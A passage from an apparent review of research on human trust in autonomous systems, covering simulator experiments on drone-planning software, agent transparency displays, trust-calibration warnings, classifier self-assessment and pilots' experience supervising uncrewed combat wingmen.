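Unlike the riverbed experiment, this one provides an estimate of what the automation could achieve alone. The vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the area in a baseline run with an "obedient" operator, who did not actively guide them. The participants averaged 63.0 per cent and beat the baseline in 80 of their 96 missions. The planner was useful but left room for improvement, so an operator with well-calibrated trust would have worked with it while continuing to steer the search.

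During the missions, people who had read the favourable remarks rated their trust about 15 per cent higher than people who had read nothing, and 24 per cent higher than people who had read the unfavourable remarks. The unfavourable remarks did not lower trust significantly. At the end of the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire, which suggests that experience with the planner mattered more by then than what people had read.

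Average area coverage was almost identical in the three groups, but mistaken strikes were more common in one. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it, and in 11 of those the operator had read the unfavourable remarks. Operators who had read those remarks also answered two of the messages sent during the mission more slowly. Clare thinks they most likely had less attention to spare and misread or missed an order. If so, priming people to be wary of the planner made them worse at a task the planner did not perform.

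### The case of the frequent gamers

Clare's most prominent result concerns the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week, who started with more trust in the planner than the others did. Gamers who had read the unfavourable remarks covered 66.0 per cent of the area, compared with 59.6 per cent for those who had read the favourable ones. The more sceptical gamers also reviewed schedules more often and created more search tasks. The remarks had no significant effect on how the other participants behaved.

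Clare concludes that gamers are prone to overtrust and that lowering their initial trust can correct it. The evidence is weak because the comparison involves groups of five and six people, and the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Clare analysed the gamers separately only after finding that they used the interface differently and were unevenly spread across another part of the experiment.

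It is also unclear whether the gamers' higher trust was misplaced. Across all 48 participants, people who played more games did not cover less of the area, and they kept track of targets better. They might still have trusted the planner too much and made up for it by using the interface faster. But the 2010 experiment found that people with gaming experience collaborated more with the planner and did better as a result, so a designer could not safely assume that gamers need to trust it less.

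### A model of when operators step in

The experiment also tested a computer model that Clare had built from earlier data, in which trust and performance affect each other.

1. The operator notices, after a delay, how quickly the vehicles are covering the area.
2. They compare this with the pace they expected. Their expectations also move slowly towards what they see.
3. A larger shortfall lowers their trust in the planner, again with a delay.
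4. As trust falls, they intervene more often by creating search tasks and reviewing schedules.
5. These interventions improve coverage, but they also take time. Once the operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, overload makes their interventions less effective.

Nobody can steer four vehicles by hand, so in Clare's model trust affects how often the operator intervenes, unlike in the threshold model of trust, where the operator either takes over or doesn't.

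Before the experiment, the model predicted coverage of 68.6 per cent after unfavourable remarks, 62.7 per cent after none and 60.3 per cent after favourable ones. The gamers' results were close to these figures, but the 48 participants as a whole did not show this pattern. The gamers were picked out as a subgroup only afterwards, so the model needs another test.

Clare also compared the 17 missions with the best coverage to the 15 with the worst. Trust stayed fairly level in the best missions. In the worst, it started higher and fell to about the same level, which Clare takes to mean that these operators recognised the planner's limits too late. But overtrust can't be the whole explanation, because the worst missions covered an average of 49.6 per cent of the area, less than the obedient baseline. An operator who had trusted the planner completely and followed its lead would probably have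 done better, so some of these operators' own interventions may have reduced coverage.

### Feedback about the score, and about the schedule

Clare's participants also saw a chart of how much area they had covered, next to a red line that supposedly showed the average for earlier users. For half of them, the line came from a weak group that had covered 53.2 per cent by the end. For the others, it came from a strong group that had covered 76.6 per cent. Clare expected the higher line to lower trust in the planner and prompt more interventions.

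The higher line mainly discouraged people. Those who saw it were 30 per cent less confident about their performance, and 79 per cent of them wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of the others. They did not differ significantly from the others in area coverage, interventions or trust in the planner. The chart showed that the team was behind, but not whether the planner was at fault or what they could do about it.

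Participants' comments suggest that they wanted to know the planner's reasons. Forty-two per cent said their trust had fallen during the missions, while 17 per cent said it had risen. One lost trust whenever a vehicle took an unexpected path. Another complained that the planner sometimes favoured low-priority tasks. Clare points out that the planner may have been allowing for fuel, speed or the abilities of each vehicle, so some of these choices could have been sound. One participant gained trust after seeing how the assignments changed with the priorities, which made the planner's reasons easier to infer.

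Another participant wrote that when a lot was happening, it was easier just to trust the planner. Clare notes that this may have been reliance caused by overload, rather than trust.

### Whether distrust spreads from one vehicle to another

An operator with several vehicles also has to decide whether one vehicle's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, distinguish component-specific trust, where the operator judges each vehicle on its own record, from system-wide trust, where an error by one vehicle lowers trust in all of them. In a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, errors by unreliable parts of a system led people to trust its reliable parts less.

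Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four co-authors tested the pull-down effect with fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, monitored four uncrewed wingmen in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios, four of which included one unreliable wingman.

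The error, as Mator and Piper describe it, was that one aircraft lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one aircraft to strike a valuable ground target, so the researchers could observe reliance as well as ask about trust.

The unreliable wingman did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it did add to the pilots' workload. The researchers also tested whether giving some of the aircraft different names and suggesting different capabilities would help pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference.

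Experience may explain why the pilots did not react like the people in Keller and Rice's experiment, but the tasks also differed. The pilots could see which aircraft had lagged, or heard about it from the controller, and the fault soon corrected itself. A more serious fault, or one with no obvious source, might have spread more distrust. With only 13 pilots, the study could also have missed a small effect. Dolan quotes Lyons as saying that the findings need to be replicated with other people and in other fields.

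Letting distrust spread from one vehicle to the others is sometimes justified. If one aircraft lags because its engine is weak, the pilot learns little about the others. But if it makes a bad decision because of an error in its planning software, and all four aircraft run the same software, the pilot has good reason to trust all of them less. At MIT, every vehicle ran a copy of the same planning module, so after such an error, an operator who distrusted only the vehicle that made it would overtrust the rest.

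A more recent simulator study comes closer to testing errors of judgement. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, asked 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience to direct four uncrewed wingmen against air defences. The system combined the wingmen's sensor data into a score for how likely each contact was to be a real target rather than a decoy. In some missions the scores were misleading, but participants could check the data from each aircraft. Participants rated their trust on a tablet throughout, and Scielzo and Lin found these ratings useful for diagnosing trust. Because the researchers knew which contacts were decoys, they could also compare how often participants followed the scores with how accurate the scores were, which is necessary for testing calibration.

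### A searcher whose method keeps changing

The MIT planner's skill and its predictability are hard to separate, because an unusual schedule could be clever or poor. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes an online experiment that varied the two separately. In it, 80 people searched a hidden grid of 49 circles for odd ones, alongside a software agent. They had 20 seconds, too little time to check every circle themselves. The agent then reported some or all of the odd circles it had found, and the person estimated the total.

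The agent's capability was the share of its finds that it reported, which was 20, 50 or 100 per cent. Its colour indicated its capability, but participants had to learn what each colour meant from experience. The agent also used one of three strategies: sweeping back and forth like a lawnmower, wandering at random, or going straight to each odd circle. The last was very effective but looked much like wandering.

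Each person did 63 searches and rated their trust after each one. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The table shows the averages for two groups. For one group, the capability changed from search to search and the strategy changed every 21 searches. For the other, the strategy changed from search to search and the capability changed every 21 searches.

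| Share of finds reported | Capability changed often | Strategy changed often |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Capability influenced these ratings much more than strategy did, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation. Within each group, a model that also included people's previous searches predicted trust better than one based on capability alone. People who met a weak agent straight after a strong one judged it partly by comparison.

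The predictable strategy seems to have affected how people searched. They tended to stay out of the area the lawnmower agent would cover, and so divided the work with it. With the other two strategies, they more often searched the edges of the grid. This supports the idea that operators need predictability to plan their own work, even when their trust depends more on competence. However, Dekarske and colleagues left a full analysis of this behaviour for later, and their agent did not change strategy during a search or in response to what it found.

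### Who changed the goals

The MIT experiments come closer than the detour experiments to measuring reliance on a system that replans, because operators could refuse a schedule. But they mainly measured how often operators reviewed schedules and how well the whole team performed. To show that trust was well calibrated, researchers would also need to check whether operators accepted the good schedules and rejected the bad ones.

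None of these experiments tested what happens to trust when the software changes its own priorities. In Clare's missions, the command centre sent new rules every five minutes about what mattered most and when the operator could destroy hostile targets, but these changes came from people, and the operator had to steer the planner accordingly. The operator also re-ranked the goals in the experiment with adjustable objectives. The fighter pilots' wingmen made flying errors, and Dekarske's agent was always looking for odd circles.

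With a display like MIT's, an operator might not notice such a change. Suppose a new schedule drops a search in the north. The planner may have dropped it because a vehicle needs fuel, or because it now gives less weight to searching than to following known targets. The list of tasks could be identical in both cases, so an operator could accept the schedule as ordinary replanning and unknowingly approve a new goal.

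## Experiments on what the system tells its operator

A display that showed the planner's goal and reasons as well as its tasks would help an operator notice when the goal changed. The detour experiments tested explanations given when a robot left its route or afterwards. Other experiments tested information that operators received throughout a mission or before deciding whether to accept a plan.

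Information from the system can raise operators' trust and help them accept good plans and reject bad ones, but it doesn't always do both. For example, a display that shows the planner's mistakes may improve decisions while lowering trust.

### One plan change at three levels

Many of the military experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains the model and reviews experiments based on it. The model draws on Endsley's theory, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. It sets out what a system should show to support each of these. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took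 into account. Level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

Suppose a strong current leads the survey vehicle to postpone part of its map. It could report the change like this:

| Level | Content | Message to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goal and plan | Leaving line 9. Next: lines 15 to 20, then back to lines 9 to 14. Goal: full map. |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Current on line 9 too strong to hold the track. A ridge shelters lines 15 to 20. Must surface by 17:00. |
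| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | Full map by 16:40, with 15% of battery left. One chance in five that the current stays strong and six lines go unmapped. |

A display can provide any level without the others, but most of the experiments add the levels in order. They therefore provide little evidence about the effect of showing predictions without reasons.

If the vehicle had abandoned the survey, the Level 1 message would have named the new goal, but the operator would have needed Level 2 to learn why the vehicle had put that goal ahead of the map. Level 2 can also help when the operator has left an instruction unstated. If a vehicle lists the constraints behind its route home and the marine reserve isn't among them, the operator has a chance to notice the omission. But people may find a missing item harder to spot than a wrong one.

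Operators also need some information before the mission starts. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes an older model by Lyons in which operators should understand what a robot is for and how it will pursue that purpose. If the robot might override a human order, they should also know when and why. The operator of the survey vehicle would therefore learn before launch which events could end the survey.

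### Choosing between an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) varied the three levels in a planning task. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. Each participant did eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with reasons added, and eight with predictions and uncertainty added as well.

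The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. A participant who always followed its top recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. To do better, participants had to notice when the agent's plan conflicted with information only they had. Operators face the same problem when they haven't told a planner about a limit.

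In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants performed better and trusted the agent more as transparency increased, without an increase in workload or response times. They were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all three levels of transparency.

The experiment can't separate the effects of predictions and uncertainty, because the display added both at once. Stowers and others separated them in a replication in which every display included reasons. Participants again performed best with the most information, including uncertainty, and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and others had also found that adding uncertainty lowered the system's usability ratings. Designers who choose displays by how much people like them may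 remove information that helps.

### A robot that weighs its own priorities

The US Army's Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies to a rally point alongside a squad of soldiers. It weighs competing "motivators", such as completing the mission and saving resources, to decide whether to continue, go around an obstacle or seek cover. This makes it more relevant to goal change than most other systems in these experiments.

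Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while they monitored the robot through a display. Each person used four versions of the display. The simplest showed the robot's surroundings, resources and current goal. The next added the main factor behind its actions, such as time. Another added predictions of its arrival time and resource use, and the fullest also showed how uncertain its information was.

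People understood the robot's reasons better when the display showed both reasons and predictions than when it showed reasons alone. An icon for "time" may be easier to understand beside an estimate that the robot will arrive late. The predictions also helped people anticipate what the robot would do, and trust was highest with this version. Marking uncertainty did not further improve understanding or significantly change trust. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

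These results show that people can follow a robot's changing priorities without much extra effort. The experiment measured understanding and trust but not decisions to accept or reject the robot's plans, so it doesn't show whether people get better at judging when to overrule it.

The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study in the same project, in which people saw the robot make a mistake. The researchers asked whether people would consider the robot less reliable even if they could see its reasoning. As the title suggests, showing the reasoning may not make up for an error. People would be right to consider a robot less reliable after a bad decision, even if its reasons were easy to follow.

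### When one more detail did harm

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages a team of robots for a person. In an earlier experiment, people became complacent when it had a high level of autonomy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether showing people the agent's reasons would prevent this.

In two experiments with 60 people each, participants supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander. Over three missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The commander's messages showed whether a reported hazard was real or had cleared, so an attentive participant could catch the wrong suggestions.

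In each experiment, 20 people received only the suggestion, 20 also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and 20 received the reason and were told how old the information was, such as one hour. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer and included how it had weighed each hazard.

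The table converts the average number of suggestions that people accepted into percentages. The trust scale runs from 12 to 84.

| Map | Message | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route only | No reason | 93% | 54% | 59 |
| Original route only | Reason | 91% | 19% | 54 |
| Original route only | Reason and age | 94% | 44% | 62 |
| Both routes | No reason | 69% | 17% | 51 |
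| Both routes | Reason | 68% | 15% | 52 |
| Both routes | Reason and age | 74% | 25% | 52 |

In the first experiment, giving people a reason cut their acceptance of bad suggestions by almost two-thirds and barely reduced their acceptance of good ones. Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. The group given only the reason was best at telling good suggestions from bad but reported the least trust in RoboLeader, significantly less than the group that also saw the age. If a designer had chosen the message that produced the most trust, people would have accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions as they did with the reason alone.

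Wright and colleagues think the report's age did harm because it was ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog had lifted, or that nobody had checked since. People who couldn't tell which may have gone along with the agent. Overload is a less likely cause, since neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the groups. Telling people that the report was probably out of date might have worked better, but the experiment did not test this.

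In the second experiment, the type of message made no significant difference to people's choices. Seeing hazards on both routes seems to have been enough to make them reject most bad suggestions, even when the system gave no reason. But they also rejected between a quarter and a third of the good ones. Their average scores were between 13.2 and 13.4 out of 18, compared with 14.1 to 15.7 in the first experiment. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 12. The fuller map appears to have replaced some overtrust with undertrust, but this comparison needs some caution because different people took part in the two experiments.

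The same display may not suit every operator. In the second experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation chose routes less well, and people with less working memory accepted more bad suggestions.

### What the early experiments add up to

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including early reports of the experiments with Mercado's planning agent, the Autonomous Squad Member and RoboLeader. Showing operators the system's reasons generally improved performance, but in some studies further information made it worse. Workload and response times mostly stayed the same. The effects on trust were inconsistent. Trust in the planning agent rose only when the display included uncertainty, while trust in the Squad Member rose when the display included reasons, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further.

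Bhaskara concludes that the findings don't settle how much or what kind of information operators should receive. The review dates from 2017 and does not calculate an average effect. Chen co-wrote most of the five studies, so they are less independent than studies from separate teams would be. It is encouraging that giving operators reasons generally helped, but the RoboLeader results show why designers should test each added detail instead of assuming that more is better.

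### Trust from a good record and trust from understanding

Operators may come to trust a system because it usually works or because they can see how it reaches its recommendations. Hussein and others compared these two kinds of trust in an experiment in which 32 people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*. Trust built mainly on reliability increased people's reliance on the swarm more than trust built on transparency did, and it was associated with fewer rejections of the swarm's recommendations overall. Trust built on transparency was associated with more correct rejections.

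Unlike a good record, the swarm's reasons give operators something to check each time. This matters even when the swarm is very reliable, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. But the link between trust and rejections is a correlation, so it might partly reflect differences between people. Those who pay closer attention to explanations may also be better at catching errors.

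Seeing how the software ranks its goals should help most when a vehicle changes its goal, because operators can then predict little from its record under earlier goals.

### What feedback costs in attention

Eloy and colleagues asked 38 students to work in pairs with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent's explanations did not affect mental demand, although explanations give operators more to read, often while they are doing something else. Both the explanations and the agent's reliability affected how much the students trusted it. When the agent communicated less, the two students in each pair also trusted each other less and their team became less cohesive.

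*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Helldin and others in which people used an automated aid to identify targets. Showing them how accurate its sensors were and how uncertain its results were improved trust and performance, but also slowed decisions and increased workload.

A simpler signal may avoid this. In a driving study that Eloy and colleagues cite, a simulated heartbeat showed how certain the automated system was, and drivers who had this signal took over faster before a collision. Eloy and colleagues also cite Miller, who argues that feedback during a task should add as little work as possible, and that richer explanations belong at other times, such as a review afterwards. That would suit the survey vehicle, which could send a few words over the slow acoustic link and keep its full reasoning in a log for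 the team to read once the vehicle is back on deck.

Feedback can even reduce workload if it helps people decide where to look. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) studied how pilots divide their attention between an autonomous system and their other duties. The pilots flew in a real aircraft during combat manoeuvres while the experiment simulated an autonomous agent in control. They carried out other combat tasks with and without a system designed to calibrate their attention. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked and measured their workload, performance and trust.

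With the attention system, the pilots' overall task performance and trust increased and their workload fell. These useful gains don't establish that trust became better calibrated, because average trust could rise through either better judgement or less caution. Better calibration would require the pilots to watch the autonomy more closely when it was likely to fail and less closely when it wasn't.

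### Warnings sent only when trust looks wrong

A system can also limit its demands on attention by staying quiet until the operator seems to trust it too much or too little. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada propose a way to decide when this has happened. They use four probabilities that a task will succeed:

- P_auto is the machine's actual chance of success.
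- P_trust is the user's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the user's actual chance of success when working manually.
- P_self is the user's estimate of P_man.

A user overtrusts the machine when they think it would do the task better than they would (P_trust > P_self), but they would actually do it better themselves (P_man > P_auto). They undertrust it when both inequalities are reversed. Nobody can observe P_trust or P_self directly, so the method infers that P_trust is higher when the user chooses the machine. The system then needs to estimate only whether the machine or the person would actually do better.

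Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather, but only 50 per cent of the time in a thunderstorm that began after the sixth checkpoint. Participants who examined the pictures themselves during the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time.

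The system sent a warning if someone chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the two previous checkpoints. The researchers compared four kinds of warning with no warning. The results cover the 116 of 194 people who inspected enough checkpoints in time.

| Warning | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
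| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who received no warning did not significantly change their behaviour in the storm, even though they could see and hear it and an on-screen indicator showed throughout that the drone's reliability had dropped. They had also learned beforehand that its reliability could vary with the weather. Advance information and a constant display were apparently not enough to break their habit of using the drone.

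The written message, which told people that their choice "might not be a good idea", worked best. People who saw it chose manual inspection significantly more often than people without a warning, and became better at telling damaged roads from sound ones. The differences in the overall share of correct inspections were not statistically significant. In the storm, the automatic inspection was no better than chance, but people who saw the written message still used it more than a third of the time.

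The warnings may have improved people's judgement, or people may simply have obeyed them. Warnings appeared only in the storm, when manual inspection was generally the better choice, so following them was usually right. To tell which happened, researchers would need to include some mistaken warnings and see whether people ignored them. The experiment also tested only overtrust, although the method is meant to detect undertrust too.

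The method would be hard to use with the survey vehicle. It learns about trust from repeated choices, but an operator whose only option is to abort the dive makes very few. It also needs a good estimate of P_auto, which the researchers set themselves. A vehicle at sea would have to work out how likely it was to fail.

### Machines that estimate their own chance of error

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the accuracy of that estimate matters. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, worked with two image classifiers. Each classifier labelled 50 pictures of things such as cats and ships, and was right 80 per cent of the time. For each picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant then had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

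The classifiers sent the same messages but estimated their confidence differently. One used the probability it assigned to its chosen label, a common but poor guide to whether the label is correct. The other used an additional neural network trained to give correct labels a score near 1 and incorrect labels a score near 0.

In the first round, with eight participants, the classifier requested help when its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50 per cent, fell by five points whenever the participant ignored a request, and rose by five whenever they stepped in without one. In the second round, with eight other participants, a model used the classifier's confidence and a prediction of the participant's trust to determine when to request help.

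The first-round results were as follows.

| Average per 50 pictures | Ordinary confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Participant replaced a correct label | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Participant let an incorrect label stand | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Final labels correct | 90% | 95% |

Participants reported about 34 per cent more trust in the classifier with learned self-assessment in the first round and 52 per cent more in the second. This increase was justified, because undertrust and overtrust both fell by about half. As with the justifications discussed earlier, identical requests for help became more useful when they matched the classifier's mistakes more closely. Some of the extra trust may have come from the score participants saw after each picture, which also became more accurate.

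The rule for adjusting the threshold could cause problems with operators who trust the machine too much. If they ignore its requests, the threshold falls and the machine asks less often, even though they are the people who most need a warning. The model in the second round may have the same weakness, since it was built to predict whether a person would help.

The task also made good judgement fairly easy. Participants could see each picture and had no other work to do, and all had experience with AI. An operator on a ship can't look at the seabed to check whether the vehicle needs help. Warmsley and colleagues expect their results to extend to more complex tasks but say this needs testing.

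Applying self-assessment to a change of goal would be harder still. The additional network could learn to recognise mistakes because someone had already labelled the training pictures. But when a vehicle abandons a survey, nobody sees what would have happened if it had carried on, so it is often unclear whether the decision was right. Simulations could supply some examples, but only of dangers that their designers thought to include. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially for complex systems in unfamiliar situations. Those are also the situations where a vehicle is most likely to need a new goal.

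## What flight tests, sea trials and practitioners report

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulators, where a bad decision by the machine did no harm. Test pilots and survey crews work with real vehicles, so their reports show what people do when a departure from the plan could destroy an aircraft or waste a day of ship time. Few of these reports measure trust directly, and many come from people who build, buy or fly the system they describe.

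### A turn the pilot overrode

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to fly alongside crewed fighters. Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate one, the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he describes changing from a pilot into "something like a dog handler" with a single keystroke. A test pilot's instinct is to stop when a machine does something odd. Search thinks this instinct can mislead people who supervise software agents, because an agent may find a solution its operator had not thought of, so its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected".

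Search describes only one surprise from a flight, and it was a mistake by the software. When the software first flew one of these aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and speed and stay inside an area on the map, so it had to decide for itself which way to turn. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance that the aircraft would turn somewhere unexpected and hit another aircraft.

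Stepping in was sensible however much Search trusted the agent. If p is the chance that a deviation is dangerous, H the harm it would do and c the cost of an override, an operator should override when

p × H > c.

In the earlier example of an adaptive vehicle, only about 3 per cent of deviations came from a fault. Even at that rate, an override is worthwhile if the fault would do more than about 30 times as much harm as the override. On a test flight, a collision is easily that much worse than a change of heading. In combat, an override might do much more harm, for example by pulling a wingman away from the fighter it is protecting. Pilots may therefore override an agent often during tests and seldom in combat, even if they trust it equally in both.

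Search gives no example from flight of a surprising decision by an autonomous system that turned out to be correct. The claim that operators will reject good decisions they don't understand is plausible but remains a prediction.

### Rating tasks by their difficulty for the agent

When an ordinary uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of approved actions. Crews tend to treat any other unexpected behavior as a malfunction. Search reviewed three draft volumes of operating manuals for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) and reports that no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

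Search proposes a separate manual for supervising agents, which would apply to any aircraft that runs the same software. It would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which can differ from their difficulty for a person. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot adjusts the route without much thought, but an agent has many more options and may cut across the area to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary. The operator may have assumed, without saying so, that a patrol follows the boundary. Similarly, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a bombing mission more easily than to an area of another shape.

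The manual would express these difficulties as probabilities. Simulators could show how reliably the agent performs each task, and operators would then consider whether its training and sensor data matched the day's conditions. This would give them roughly the rate at which a healthy agent deviates, which they need to interpret any particular deviation. However, a simulator can only cover situations its designers included. Search also acknowledges that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make errors if the latest software update had a bug.

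The difficulty rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. According to Search, a person landing a drone with a joystick can handle only one, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas could handle hundreds. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy might manage to give one instruction every five minutes. The same task should therefore be rated more difficult when the operator is in that cockpit than when they are at a desk.

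*Search* rejects two simpler remedies. It argues that telling operators to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague to help, and that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is the wrong place for limits on individual subsystems. But the proposal doesn't include a threshold for how likely an error must be before an operator should step in. A pilot with a few seconds to decide would most want to know that threshold.

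*Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey's warning on 1 December 2026 that pilots' mental load still needs work before the drones enter service. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production and expects them in service around the end of the decade, but it is unclear how many drones each pilot will control. Past proposals range from three to eight.

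Operators can reduce their load by giving broader instructions. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a flight in which a fighter pilot gave an uncrewed wingman high-level directives. Such orders take less time to give, but they leave more for the software to interpret.

Pilots seem willing to give autonomous software more discretion once they have some experience with it. In AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), a panel discussion among Air Force officers, Colonel Timothy Helfrich recalls that pilots who first tried the control display wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it short "plays" instead. This change could reflect well-calibrated trust or growing complacency. To tell which, the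 team would need to know whether the simulated runs included failures, and whether pilots using the simpler display still caught them.

### Pilots who want a repeatable wingman

In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a Navy fighter pilot and tactics instructor, asks how pilots can be confident that an uncrewed wingman will be "repeatable, consistent". Pilots can expect this of a fellow naval aviator, whose wings show that the wearer has been through an established training programme and will behave in a standard way. Jbeily thinks building the same confidence in an uncrewed wingman must include thorough debriefs and some live flights, even though the wingman may be hundreds of miles away in combat and the pilot may never see it.

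An article from the U.S. Naval Institute similarly argues that aircrew trust their colleagues and aircraft because repeated checks show that both perform predictably and consistently, so autonomous wingmen should pass increasingly difficult assessments before they take on more missions.

These views are partly compatible with Search's. An agent can be repeatable, always responding to the same data in the same way, and still surprise a pilot who doesn't have that data. Search makes much the same point, that an agent's behaviour can look random even though it comes from a trained model and has tendencies people can measure.

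Jbeily and Search differ over how much freedom a wingman should have in how it does its job. Jbeily wants to know how it will behave. Search thinks improvisation is the reason to buy an agent, and that a service unwilling to allow it should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead. Each seems right for a different kind of flying. A pilot in close formation needs to know where the wingman will be in the next few seconds, so even a clever turn is dangerous if nobody expects it. A pilot supervising a distant patrol can tolerate an odd route as long as the aircraft stays in its area and does its job.

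They also differ on how far trust in one aircraft should extend to another. Search recommends a single manual for every aircraft that shares the software, so that lessons from one can quickly reach the whole fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends tying each AI closely to a particular platform and mission, just as a pilot qualified on the F/A-18 isn't qualified to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft. The services could share what they learn about the software but still approve each aircraft separately. That would be slower, but it would guard against assuming software that works well in one airframe will work equally well in another.

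The dispute is not simply between the Navy and the Air Force. On the AFA panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, said that trust comes from seeing the aircraft do what you expected "over and over again". Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, quoted in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), likewise said that operators have to build up a basis for trust over time.

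Jensen also pointed out that other crews need to trust the aircraft, as well as the person giving it orders. In a formation of 150 aircraft, every crew has to believe that the autonomous ones will stay in their assigned block of airspace. This suggests a compromise in which the aircraft is strictly predictable at the edges of its block but free to improvise inside it, similar to the bounds on goal change described earlier.

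### A record that restarts with every update

Jensen's unit treats the software much like a student pilot. The software must first show that it can fly, stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, and the unit then adds harder tasks as confidence grows. The panelists saw an advantage in building this trust during the aircraft's development rather than after squadrons receive it.

The same team wants to update the software quickly, and Jensen hopes that crews will one day report a problem after a flight and fly a corrected version the next morning. In February 2026, one aircraft switched from one company's mission software to another's mid-flight. Quick corrections are useful, but software can change overnight in ways a student pilot can't. A pilot who trusted the old version has less reason to trust the new one until somebody has checked that the correction didn't break anything else.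 Repeating the earlier tests in simulation after every update would preserve some of the value of the old version's record.

A related problem is how to debrief an autonomous aircraft. After a flight, a crew can ask a human wingman why they did something, and keep asking until they find an error in perception, decision or execution. Jensen wants to question a language model about the aircraft's decisions in the same way, so that a software engineer doesn't have to search through code during the debrief. Helfrich's team is working out which commands and parts of the software's logic it can extract. The model's explanations need to draw on that record, because a model that could justify any turn equally convincingly would raise pilots' trust after bad decisions as well as good ones.

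### Hands over the disengage switch

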